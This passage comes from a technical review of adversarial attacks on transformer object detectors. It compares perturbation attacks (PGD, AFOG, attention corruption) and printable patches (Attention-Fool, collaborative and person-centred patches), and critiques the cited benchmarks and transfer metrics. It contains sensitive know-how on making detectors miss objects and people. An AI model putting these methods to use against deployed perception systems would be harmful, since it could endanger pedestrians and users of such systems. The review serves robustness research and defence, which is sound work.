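| | DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 33.6 | 19.5 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| | DETR-R101-DC5 | 44.9 | 35.4 | 20.5 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| KITTI | DETR-R50 | 37.8 | 32.4 | 8.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| | DETR-R50-DC5 | 35.2 | 20.9 | 9.7 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| | DETR-R101 | 36.7 | 21.9 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
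| | DETR-R101-DC5 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The 0.03 for PGD appears to be the size of each step, since Nazeri and colleagues separately limit the total change to 10/255, or 0.039. FGSM at 0.1 can therefore change each pixel by more than twice as much as PGD can. It still does less damage, leaving DETR-R50 at 18.8 on COCO, compared with 9.5 under PGD. PGD measures the gradient ten times, which helps the attacker more than FGSM's larger change does.

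An FGSM score at a single perturbation size can be misleading. On KITTI, DETR-R50 seems far more robust than the other three DETR versions at a size of 0.03, with a score of 32.4 against 21 to 23, but at 0.05 all four score between 16 and 18.

A deeper backbone gives no consistent protection. DETR-R101 retains 20% of its clean COCO score under PGD at 0.03, while DETR-R50 retains 23%. In the corruption tests by Michaelis and colleagues, by contrast, Faster R-CNN retained more of its score with ResNet-101 than with ResNet-50.

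Under PGD, the KITTI detectors retain only 10% to 13% of their clean scores, compared with 20% to 23% on COCO. Street scenes may be easier to attack, or the DETRs may not have adapted fully to KITTI when they were retrained. A Faster R-CNN that Nazeri and colleagues also retrained for 25 epochs scored 55.3 on clean KITTI images, well above any of the DETRs.

The attack designed for DETR does better than PGD at 0.03 on COCO but worse on KITTI. Nazeri and colleagues argue that its perturbations are much less visible than PGD's, but they base this on example pictures and give no measurements of the changes. They also call their attacks untargeted, although the formula they print for C&W pushes the detector towards a chosen class.

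### Twelve detectors at 8/255

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, tested a wider range of detectors with an attack called AFOG. It is a form of PGD with a second set of adjustable numbers:

x′ = Π(x + A ⊙ P)

P is the perturbation, A is a map of weights and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. All the weights start at 1. At each step, the attack updates P and A to increase the errors in the detector's classes and boxes, so the perturbation becomes stronger where it does more damage. Yahn and colleagues call A an attention map, but it is separate from any attention inside the detector, so AFOG also works on detectors without attention.

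The weights make only a moderate difference. They lower the attacked score by 15.1% on average. The largest reduction is 30.6%, on a detector with an InternImage backbone. AFOG lowers that detector's score from 56.9 to 7.3, and the same attack without the weights would lower it to roughly 10, so ordinary PGD steps cause most of the drop.

AFOG doesn't need labels because it treats the detector's output on the clean image as the correct answer. Two variants replace this answer with a false one and try to make the detector produce it. In AFOG-V, the vanishing attack, the false answer is an empty list. In AFOG-F, the fabrication attack, it is everything the detector predicted, including low-confidence predictions, with every confidence raised to 1.

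All three attacks used a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. These are the mAP scores on COCO:

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DINO, ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
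| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Standard AFOG is weak against DETA and AlignDETR, which makes them look more robust than they are. DETA scores 25.6 under standard AFOG but 3.7 under AFOG-V, and AlignDETR drops from 18.1 to 1.6. Standard AFOG may be weaker here because both detectors depart from DETR's strict one-to-one matching, which might leave more queries able to report the same object, but Yahn and colleagues did not test this. For all twelve detectors, the lowest of the three attacked scores is between 0.9 and 5.1.

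Yahn and colleagues asked whether DINO's denoising training would make the detector harder to attack, but it does not help much either. With the same ResNet-50 backbone, DINO scored slightly higher than DETR under standard AFOG (5.3 against 4.1) but lower under AFOG-V (1.5 against 4.5). This may be because denoising training adds errors to the boxes, whereas the attack changes the pixels.

Large-scale pretraining protects far less against these perturbations than against unfamiliar images. EVA had the highest score on COCO-O's sketches, cartoons and other unusual pictures, but a DINO detector with an EVA backbone falls from 62.1 to 4.1 under AFOG-V.

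The detectors make different errors under attack. In one example, AFOG made DETR report a large couch that was not there. In another, the detector with the EVA backbone still drew the right box around a couch but labelled it a bed. When AFOG fails, the detector most often still correctly detects the main subject of the picture, such as a person.

Yahn and colleagues describe the perturbations as imperceptible. The attack on DETR-R50 alters about 97% of the pixels, by an average of 0.017, or about 4 steps out of 255. The altered image's structural similarity to the original, a computed measure that equals 1 for identical images, is 0.87. These figures measure the size of the change but don't establish that people would miss it, especially in smooth areas such as a clear sky. Asking people to pick out the altered image would give more direct evidence.

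The attack is also cheap. On one A100 graphics processor, it took about 1.5 seconds per image for DETR-R50 and 54 seconds for EVA.

### Perturbing the encoder's attention

The attacks so far raise errors in the detector's output. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, instead chose perturbations that disrupt attention in the encoder, without using the detector's errors at all. Their attack begins by running the detector on the clean image and selecting the grid positions that lie inside confidently detected objects. For each of these positions, it records the attention scores in the last encoder layer before the exponential turns them into weights. It then computes a corrupted version of the scores and uses PGD to make the detector's actual scores match it:

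minimise over |δ| ≤ ε: average of (Z(x + δ) − Z*)²

Z(x + δ) stands for the attention scores on the perturbed image and Z* for the corrupted scores. Jayasundara and colleagues tried four kinds of corruption:

- Dispersion makes all the scores equal, so the position takes in information evenly from the whole image.
- Re-ranking reverses their order, so the most important location becomes the least important.
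- Permutation shuffles them at random among the locations.
- Peak-suppression gives the highest score to the location that had the lowest and sets all the others to the minimum.

Suppose that there are only three locations, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The attacks would aim for these scores and weights:

| Target | Scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
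| Dispersion | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Re-ranking | 0, 1, 2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| Permutation (one example) | 1, 0, 2 | 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 |
| Peak-suppression | 0, 0, 2 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 |

The same targets work for DINO's deformable attention, with a few sampled points in place of the whole grid. With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, the attack gave these mAP scores on COCO:

| Detector | Clean | Random noise | Dispersion | Re-ranking | Permutation | Peak-suppression |
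|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 39.9 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 56.2 | 4.73 | 1.44 | 9.22 | 1.59 |

Random noise within the same budget leaves DETR-R50 with 95% of its clean score and DINO with 99%, so the failures depend on the direction of the changes, not just their size. A good score on a noise benchmark is therefore poor evidence of how a detector will perform under attack.

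Jayasundara and colleagues report that the attack lowers DETR-R50's score further with a perturbation budget of 2/255 than AFOG does with 8/255.

However, a small change in the calculation can make the attack much weaker. Applying the same dispersion target to the final attention weights instead of the attention scores raised DETR-R50's score from 0.97 to 7.96. Testing only the weaker version would have made the detector look about eight times as robust.

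Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability lies in the attention itself. The scores show that an attacker can break the detector by targeting its attention, but the perturbation passes through the backbone first and changes the features there too, so it is harder to tell where the weakness lies.

### Checking the comparisons between attacks

Yahn and colleagues compare AFOG with eleven earlier attacks, using scores from other papers. Some of these are for DETR-R50:

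| Attack | Budget | How the attacker computed it | DETR-R50 mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 0.039 | on surrogates, with feedback from the target | 34.9 |
| OATB | 0.078 | on the target, according to Yahn and colleagues | 26.6 |
| RAD | 0.063 | on a surrogate | 27.2 |
| GHFD | 0.063 | on a surrogate | 12.7 |
| GARSDC | 0.05 | on a surrogate, over 3,000 steps | 6.0 |
| AFOG | 0.031 | on the target | 4.1 |

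AFOG does the most damage with the smallest budget, but it also has access to the target's gradients, which several of the others lack. The paper's largest claimed improvement, 83%, comes from comparing AFOG's 7.3 on a Swin detector with 42.3 for GHFD, whose perturbations were meant to transfer from Faster R-CNN. A white-box attack should beat a transfer attack by a wide margin even if its design is no better.

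*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the score for EBAD, which measures how well an attack built on one DETR works on another. AttentionFool, another attack in the comparison, places a visible patch on the image, so it has no comparable limit on perturbation size.

Ordinary PGD would have been a more informative baseline. In tests by Nazeri and colleagues, it lowered DETR-R50's score to 9.5 with a budget of 0.039 and to 7.0 with a larger step size. The two papers' experiments differ in other ways, but AFOG's lead over these PGD results is much smaller than over most attacks in its own table.

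Jayasundara and colleagues reuse most of the same table and add their own attack at the bottom. They also compare it with AFOG on eight detectors, using dispersion every time, and report that it does better on seven of them. But they include only standard AFOG, even though the AFOG paper also gives scores for AFOG-V:

| Detector | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
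| DETR-R101 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

AFOG-V does more damage than dispersion on all six DINO detectors, so dispersion is the strongest attack here only on the two original DETRs. This weakens the claim that attacking attention directly works better than attacking the output. For detectors with deformable attention, an attack that pushes every prediction towards "no object" is usually at least as effective.

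The comparison also slightly understates the attention attack, because dispersion is not its best target for DINO. Re-ranking lowered the Swin-L version to 1.44. When each method uses its best variant, the attention attack still leads on Swin-L, but the gap shrinks from 7.3 against 1.44 to 2.4 (AFOG-V) against 1.44. Re-ranking might also do better on the other five, for which Jayasundara and colleagues report only dispersion.

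### Transfer from one detector to another

An attacker who doesn't have the target's weights needs a perturbation that transfers. Nazeri and colleagues measure this with a transfer rate, which is the number of points the target loses divided by the number the source loses:

transfer rate = (target's clean mAP − target's attacked mAP) / (source's clean mAP − source's attacked mAP)

PGD attacks transfer between versions of DETR at rates close to 100%. PGD images computed on DETR-R50 lowered its score by 32.5 points and transferred to DETR-R101-DC5 at a rate of 109.3%, lowering that model's score by 35.5 points, from 44.9 to 9.4. An attack computed directly on DETR-R101-DC5 lowered its score to 9.0, so the attacker gained almost nothing from having the target model's weights.

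The attack transferred from DETR-R50 probably cut a Faster R-CNN's accuracy by nearly half, although Nazeri and colleagues describe the transfer as limited. The transfer rate was 54.8%, and 54.8% of the 32.5-point drop is 17.8 points. They do not list the Faster R-CNN's clean COCO score, but ResNet-50 versions in other studies score about 37.

The transfer rate can also give a misleading impression of which attacks transfer best. These are the results for perturbations computed on DETR-R50 and tested on Faster R-CNN, with the last column calculated from the other two:

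| Attack | Points DETR-R50 lost | Transfer rate | Points Faster R-CNN lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (0.05) | 12.7 | 66.9% | 8.5 |
| PGD (0.03) | 32.5 | 54.8% | 17.8 |
| C&W (c = 3) | 31.5 | 66.7% | 21.0 |
| Attack designed for DETR | 33.6 | 43.5% | 14.6 |

FGSM does the least damage to Faster R-CNN of the attacks in the table, so someone trying to break an unknown detector would do better with C&W or PGD. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that FGSM transfers best to Faster R-CNN, but it has the highest transfer rate because it does little damage to DETR.

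A similar problem affects the comparison between datasets. On KITTI, the rate for PGD from DETR-R50 to Faster R-CNN is 77.6%. Because Faster R-CNN is more accurate on KITTI than on COCO, Nazeri and colleagues suggest that accuracy may trade off against robustness. The KITTI rate corresponds to a loss of 25.9 points out of 55.3, or 47%. On COCO, the estimated loss is 17.8 points out of about 37, or 48%. Faster R-CNN therefore loses about the same share of its accuracy on both datasets, and the rate is higher on KITTI because the model's accuracy before the attack is higher.

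The backbone may affect transfer more than the rest of the detector does. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds that perturbations transfer between models with the same type of backbone, even when the backbones differ in depth or one model detects objects while the other outlines them. Transfer is less evident between a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and one with a Swin backbone.

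This fits the results from Jayasundara and colleagues, who tested whether perturbations transfer between DETR-R50 and DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone. Perturbations computed on DETR lowered DINO's score from 49.2 to 12.2, and those computed on DINO lowered DETR's from 42.1 to 12.4. The two detectors use different kinds of attention but share a type of backbone.

The backbone can't be the whole explanation, though. The Faster R-CNN in the experiments by Nazeri and colleagues also had a ResNet-50, but PGD perturbations transferred to it much less well than to the other DETRs. A clearer test would apply perturbations from DETR-R50 to DINO and Faster R-CNN, each tested once with a ResNet-50 backbone and once with Swin. If the backbone matters most, both ResNet-50 detectors should lose more accuracy than either Swin detector.

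### Transformers against convolutional detectors

Nazeri and colleagues write that DETR is as vulnerable as convolutional detectors, but the only convolutional detector they tested was Faster R-CNN, and they never computed an attack directly on it. Yahn and colleagues did run white-box attacks on three convolutional detectors. They used Pascal VOC instead of COCO, because the attacks they wanted to compare with had results on that dataset. TOG is an earlier white-box attack with the same budget:

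| Detector | Clean | AFOG | TOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.4 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| SSD-300 | 76.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

(The paper's text gives slightly different AFOG scores, 2.6 for YOLOv3 and 2.1 for Faster R-CNN.)

All three fail as badly as the transformers do. AFOG leaves them with 1% to 4% of their clean scores, compared with 10% for DETR-R50. The gap doesn't show that DETR is more robust, because Pascal VOC has only 20 classes and the detectors were trained differently. TOG damages YOLOv3 more than AFOG does, so AFOG doesn't always find the worst case for convolutional detectors either.

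The six DINO detectors with large backbones allow a closer comparison because they differ only in their backbones and share a test dataset. ConvNeXt and InternImage are convolutional, Swin-L, ViTDet and EVA use attention, and FocalNet replaces attention with another operation. Under AFOG-V, the convolutional backbones score 1.9 and 2.8, both within the range of the attention backbones, which score 0.9, 2.4 and 4.1. Transformer backbones do not show the advantage here that they had on corrupted images, although the backbones also vary in pretraining and size.

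Training against attacks seems to matter more than the choice between convolution and attention. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) found that robust detectors needed backbones pre-trained on adversarial images. The detectors that Yahn and colleagues attacked had only ordinary training.

At 8/255, the scores are also too low to rank the designs. Detectors that score 1.9 and 2.8 are both useless, and a slightly better attack could reverse their order. A more informative experiment would attack a DETR and a Faster R-CNN with the same backbone and training data, using several strong attacks and gradually increasing the budget from zero. If one lost half its clean score at 0.5/255 and the other at 1/255, that would be evidence of a real difference. Nguyen and colleagues call for standardised evaluation of attacks on detectors, and a shared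 set of small budgets would be a useful part of it. So far, the evidence supports the claim that both families fail under white-box attack, but does not establish which fails first.

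## Visible patches and stickers

An adversarial patch is a visible region of pixels that an attacker computes to make a detector fail. It can change pixels completely but only within a small area, whereas the perturbations in the last section could change every pixel but only by a few steps. In a photograph 800 pixels high and 1,056 wide, a patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers about 0.5% of the image. An attacker can print the patch and put it on a wall or a T-shirt, without tampering with the camera's image files.

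An ordinary occluding object, such as a parked car, hides what is behind it but usually has little effect on how well a detector handles the rest of the scene. A patch also hides what is behind it, but its pattern can cause errors on objects it doesn't touch. To separate the two effects, researchers can replace the patch with a plain grey square of the same size. If the square lowers a detector's score by 2 points and the patch lowers it by 30, the pattern accounts for 28 of those points.

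### Stickers at random positions

Zou and colleagues put adversarial stickers of random size at random positions on 128 photographs from COCO's validation set. Unlike the photographs in their masking test, these were not part of the detectors' training data. They report using ResNet-101 backbones and obtained these scores:

| Detector | mAP | Average precision at IoU 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 54.8 | 74.3 |
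| DETR | 51.2 | 72.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 49.5 | 67.4 |

The detectors can't be ranked by robustness from these scores, because the paper gives no scores for the same photographs without stickers. If those clean scores were 58 for DETR and 50 for Faster R-CNN, for example, Faster R-CNN would have kept 99% of its score and DETR only 88%, even though DETR scores higher in the table.

Scores from the full validation set can't be compared directly with the sticker scores. DETR with a ResNet-101 backbone scores 43.5 on the full set and 51.2 on the 128 photographs with stickers. The stickers are unlikely to have raised the score, so the 128 photographs were probably easier or the scoring more lenient. As in the masking test, Zou and colleagues ignored predicted boxes that overlapped the target box by less than 50%. In one of their examples, DETR labels a sticker as a person with 96% confidence. The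 rule excludes a false detection like this from the score if it is far from any real object.

Another problem is that Zou and colleagues describe how they scaled and placed the stickers but not how they computed the pixels. They mention no optimisation against each detector. If they computed the stickers on one of the three detectors, the test was a white-box attack on that detector and only a transfer attack on the other two. If they used no detector, the test measures how well each model performs with a conspicuous object in the image.

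A sticker changes the existing tokens in DETR's grid without adding new ones. This contradicts Zou and colleagues' argument that a sticker misdirects DETR's attention by producing an unnecessary new set of queries, keys and values. Their map of attention on a sticker is also weak evidence of misdirection, since a detector has to attend to any conspicuous object to classify it. They observed that a sticker affected the detection of other objects only when it overlapped them, but a patch optimised to exploit global attention can affect them without any overlap.

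### How one token can take most of the attention

In global attention, the weights for each reading position add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if the others lose it. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens with equal attention scores (the values before the exponential). Each then has a weight of 0.1%. If one token's score rises by s, its weight becomes

eˢ / (eˢ + 999)

| Rise in score | Weight of that token |
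|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

If 1,000 tokens have equal attention scores and one score rises by 10, the other 999 tokens share only 4% of the attention weight, so the attention output contains little information about the rest of the photograph.

To disrupt the whole image, the token needs a high score at nearly every reading position. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains why a single change can achieve this. In trained transformers, the query vectors often lie close together, as do the key vectors, and the two groups are far apart. For example, if every query is (−3, 0) and every key is (3, 0), every dot product is −9. A patch that moves one key to (0, 0) raises its dot product with every query to 0. Without the scaling by √d′, this rise of 9 gives the token 89% of the attention at every reading position. If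 half the queries were instead at (3, 0), no single move could raise the score for both halves, because moving the key towards one would move it away from the other.

Training can also make the model easier to attack in this way. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the maximum factor by which an encoder layer's query and key matrices can together stretch a vector. In DETR, this factor rises from about 1.3 before training to between 8 and 50 afterward, depending on the layer. With a larger factor, a small change in a token can change its attention scores more.

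Ordinary gradient attacks tend to miss this weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than through the values. The table shows what may be one reason. Raising the score from 0 to 1 adds less than 0.2 percentage points of attention weight, while raising it from 6 to 7 adds about 24. An attack that starts at a low score therefore gets little gradient for changing the attention. Their attack, Attention-Fool, raises the scores directly. Jayasundara and colleagues also did more damage by targeting scores than by targeting weights.

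### Small patches in the corner

Lovisotto and colleagues tested the Attention-Fool attack against four versions of DETR on 100 COCO validation photographs. They placed a patch near the top left corner and optimised it over 1,000 steps to make the detector predict "no object". The attack is white-box and, as formulated, optimises the patch for a single image. They targeted a single token in the first encoder layer because they suspected that the transition from the convolutional backbone to the encoder was especially fragile.

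They left out predicted boxes and real objects that lay mostly under the patch, so the scores measure damage to the rest of the image. In the table, ordinary patches are optimised only on the detector's output, while Attention-Fool patches are also optimised on the attention target. DC5 again means a finer feature grid.

| Patch | DETR-R50 | DETR-R50-DC5 | DETR-R101 | DETR-R101-DC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
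| None | 53.0 | 54.3 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| 64 × 64, ordinary | 34.9 | 17.7 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| 64 × 64, Attention-Fool | 21.0 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 56 × 56, ordinary | 37.7 | 24.1 | 32.1 | 38.3 |
| 56 × 56, Attention-Fool | 28.2 | 14.7 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| 48 × 48, ordinary | 42.1 | 27.7 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| 48 × 48, Attention-Fool | 34.9 | 18.9 | 9.8 | 17.1 |

The abstract's claim that patches reduce DETR's mAP below 3 holds only for DETR-R101 with the largest patch. DETR-R50 retains 40% of its clean score under the same attack and 66% with the smallest patch. The attention target lowers the score in all twelve comparisons, by 24 to 31 points for the two ResNet-101 versions but only 7 to 14 points for the two ResNet-50 versions. Lovisotto and colleagues don't explain this difference.

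Patches optimised only to attract attention, regardless of their effect on the detector's output, did more damage than ordinary patches in nine of the twelve cases. The exceptions were DETR-R50 with the two smaller patches and DETR-R50-DC5 with the smallest.

The best evidence that one token is responsible comes from an experiment in which Lovisotto and colleagues reran the attack but replaced the targeted token with the same token from the clean image, leaving the other tokens affected by the patch. For DETR-R101 with a 64 × 64 Attention-Fool patch, this raised the score from 2.1 to 48.9. For ordinary patches, it raised the same detector's score only from 31.8 to 33.4. Attention-Fool therefore does most of its damage through one token, whereas an ordinary patch does its damage through many. The recovery also shows that hiding the corner of the image matters little.

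Because the experiment included no convolutional detector, it can't establish that DETR is easier to attack with a patch than Faster R-CNN is. Lovisotto and colleagues compared convolutional and transformer image classifiers, using a patch that covered 0.5% of the picture. With the patch in the corner, ResNet50 still classified 49.0% of images correctly, compared with 13.1% for DeiT-B and 0.1% for ViT-B, both vision transformers. Moving the patch to the centre lowered ResNet50's accuracy to 31.1% but made little difference to the transformers. This fits the idea that a transformer can process a patch equally well anywhere in the image.

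*On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) introduced a patch that suppresses almost all detections by YOLOv3, a convolutional detector, including those of objects relatively far from the patch. Global attention gives a patch a direct way to affect distant detections, but patches can also do this without it.

### Redirecting deformable attention

Deformable attention doesn't compare queries with keys, so a patch can't increase the attention it receives by changing a key. A token in a corner of the image has no direct effect on a position that doesn't sample it, however extreme the token's values are.

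An attacker can instead try to move the points that a deformable transformer's attention samples. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023; conference version *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, 2025) presents four white-box attacks of this kind. One draws the sampling points towards chosen locations, and another pushes them away. A third uses a standalone patch that draws the points to itself and also raises the detector's errors. The fourth uses collaborative patches, in which a source patch directs the points to a target patch that raises the errors.

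Alam and colleagues computed the patches on 360 COCO images and tested them on another 40. Deformable DETR's average precision on the clean images was about 50. The supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* gives these scores under attack:

| Attack | Evenly spaced patches | Randomly placed patches |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack on global attention | 40.5 | 49.0 |
| Sampling points drawn to chosen locations | 5.5 | 22.1 |
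| Sampling points pushed away | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| Standalone patch | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Collaborative patches | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two attacks that only move the sampling points are the clearest evidence that misdirection is harmful, because they don't use the detector's errors. Pushing the points away worked at least as well as drawing them in, which suggests that the detector can fail because its positions read the wrong places, even if no single token dominates the result.

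The patches still have to influence positions across the image, which may explain why spacing them evenly helps. Alam and colleagues also found that the attacks worked better with more patches and less well when the detector had more attention layers.

Collaborative patches also weaken MVDeTr, which combines seven camera views of a scene using deformable attention that can sample from any of them. Placed in only three views, the patches lowered its detection accuracy to between 27 and 46 on a scale where 100 is perfect, depending on patch size, compared with 88 under the earlier attack.

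It is less certain how well deformable attention resists the earlier attack, because the evidence is an attack that failed. The same supplement reports that whole-image perturbations of up to 32/255 left Deformable DETR's score at 50.0. Yahn and colleagues lowered the detector's score to 1.5 with a budget of 8/255, so the supplement's test was clearly far from the worst case. A better adaptation of the attack on global attention might also do more damage than the table shows.

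### Patches on people and attacks on the decoder

A practical attacker would want one patch that works on many images and unfamiliar detectors. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) computed patches on DETR and tested them on five other detection transformers. Each patch was centred on a person, and its side was 0.13 times the height of the person's box, or 26 pixels for someone 200 pixels tall.

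Wang and colleagues' attack increases attention only between the patch and the person it is on, whereas Attention-Fool increases it across the whole image. They argue that people and backgrounds have such different features that one patch can't easily attract attention from both.

Second, the attack targets cross-attention, the step in which the decoder's object queries draw information from the encoder's output. The decoder adds the result to each query's existing vector. Wang and colleagues found that in later decoder layers the sum increasingly resembles the existing vector, so a patch has less influence. Their attack reduces the existing vector's share relative to the information from the image.

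The reported losses are the points each detector lost in average precision for people at an IoU threshold of 0.50. The scores below are the clean scores on INRIA Person, a pedestrian dataset, minus these losses. AdvPatch is a simpler attack that only pushes predictions towards "no object".

| Detector | Clean | AdvPatch | Localized Query Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-DETR | 80.9 | 48.1 | 16.5 |
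| DAB-DETR | 79.8 | 53.5 | 19.4 |
| Conditional DETR | 75.0 | 36.8 | 6.5 |
| Deformable DETR | 81.2 | 44.7 | 24.6 |
| DINO | 85.0 | 68.3 | 46.5 |

Deformable DETR's large drop shows that its sparse attention gives limited protection against a patch placed on the object. Even AdvPatch, which doesn't target attention, lowered its score by 36 points. DINO dropped the least. It has a Swin backbone, while the other four detectors use ResNet-50. This fits the evidence that perturbations transfer best between backbones of the same type, although DINO was also trained differently from the others.

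The attack on cross-attention makes only a small contribution. Added to AdvPatch on its own, it increased the average loss from 30.1 to 34.4 points. Adding the encoder attack alone increased it to 51.2, and using both increased it to 57.7. (The paper prints 51.98 for the encoder attack, but its five results average 51.20.)

These gains also depend heavily on how the attack weights its objectives. The full attack adjusts these weights during optimisation. With equal weights, the average loss was 38.4 points, slightly less than the 39.3 for GNS, the strongest competing method. The difference between attacks may therefore be due as much to tuning as to the choice of attention mechanism.

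On photographs of people from COCO, the paper reports an average loss of 33.8 points, but the five results it lists average 39.2. Both figures are higher than the 28.9 for GNS, so the attack ranks first in either case, by about 5 or 10 points.

### Printed patches and real cameras

All the scores so far come from digital tests, in which researchers paste the patch into an image file. A printed patch also has to work despite the printer's colours, the lighting, the viewing angle and the camera's processing. Attackers can prepare for this by optimising a patch over many simulated changes in rotation, scale and brightness, an approach *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) describes in its review of physical attacks.

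Much of the physical evidence concerns convolutional detectors. The patch in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* suppressed YOLOv3's detections of objects the patch did not touch, on live webcam video. *APRICOT* (2019) introduced a dataset of printed patches photographed in real scenes. Circular and square patches were computed for ten object categories on each of three convolutional detectors, including Faster R-CNN. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches remained effective when printed and photographed, and when placed in real scenes.

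*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) tests its attack on several detectors, including a transformer, YOLOS. The attack uses only the detector's output scores. By the paper's strict measure, it suppressed detection in 89.7% of cases for Faster R-CNN, 77.5% for YOLOv5 and 59.1% for YOLOS. These percentages are not success rates for printed patches, which were tested in a separate pilot. In that pilot, the effect carried over to different viewpoints and objects.

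The lower rate for YOLOS doesn't show that it is harder to attack in the worst case, because an attack without gradients can make a transformer appear much more robust than it is. Lovisotto and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the classifier ViT-B from 85.0% to 49.8% with a gradient-free search, and to 0.1% with white-box patches.

Wang and colleagues tested DETR's descendants more directly. They displayed a patch on a tablet, filmed the scene with a phone and ran Anchor-DETR and Deformable DETR on the video, counting detections with a confidence above 0.7. They show selected frames in which the attack works but give no success rate. They also found that the lighting, the viewing angle and the display medium all affected the result. A tablet produces its own light, so a patch that works on a screen may not work on paper or cloth.

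Alam and colleagues suggest printing their patches on T-shirts, bags or tents, but they tested them only digitally. They found that reusing one patch at several positions worked about as well as using a separate patch for each, which would make printing more practical. They did not test whether a patch would still work if the fabric folded or the distance changed.

### Covering a patch

A system that can find a patch can paint over it before running the detector. Bunzel and Gelbing (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Robustness against Occlusion*, tested digital covers of various sizes and colours on APRICOT photographs and on COCO images with a patch called robust DPatch. They conclude that covering a located patch can neutralise it. Covering also takes less computation than inpainting, which replaces the patch with an invented background, and avoids the false objects that diffusion-based inpainting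 often introduces.

DETR recovered when Lovisotto and colleagues replaced one token, so covering the patch would plausibly also work against Attention-Fool. Covering might be less reliable against collaborative patches. If the system covered only the target patch, the source patch could still send the sampling points to the wrong places, and that alone was enough to do serious damage.

The cover hides whatever is beneath it, so the amount of useful information lost depends on the patch's position. Covering a patch in an empty corner loses almost nothing, but covering one on a distant pedestrian could hide most of the person. False alarms also remove useful information, because a system that mistakes a road sign for a patch would erase the sign.

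The defence depends on locating the patch, so an attacker who knows how the locator works can try to design a patch that it misses. A fair test would let the attacker optimise against the locator and the detector together, then report accuracy on both patched and clean images. Adversarial training against patches, as in *PBCAT* (2025), changes the detector itself and so needs no locator.

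## What causes the failures: evidence from inside the model

Attention visibly changes when a detection transformer fails, but this change could be a symptom rather than the cause. In DETR, the backbone processes the pixels before the encoder applies attention, so damaged backbone features could disturb both the attention and the detections. Many researchers nonetheless blame the failures on attention, which distinguishes these detectors from older ones.

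### What attention maps show

An attention map shows how much weight one position in the encoder gives to every other position. In a clean photograph, a position on an elephant typically gives most of its weight to other positions on the elephant.

Zou and colleagues plotted attention maps for their masked photographs. With a few black patches, the attention stayed on the visible parts of the object. As they masked more of the picture, the attention spread out, and DETR could no longer locate the object accurately. Impulse noise had the opposite effect, shrinking attention to a position's immediate surroundings.

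Yahn and colleagues tracked attention in the last encoder layer of DETR-R50 while AFOG attacked a photograph of an elephant. By the eighth step, the position they had marked on the elephant no longer attended to the rest of the animal. They also compared one successful attack with two failed ones. The marked positions lost their connection to the object only in the successful one, and DETR still detected the object in the other two. They call this loss "catastrophic forgetting", but AFOG doesn't change the detector's weights, so DETR would still find the elephant in the clean photograph.

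Nazeri and colleagues found that their attacks also altered DETR's attention maps, and concluded that attention is less robust than one might expect.

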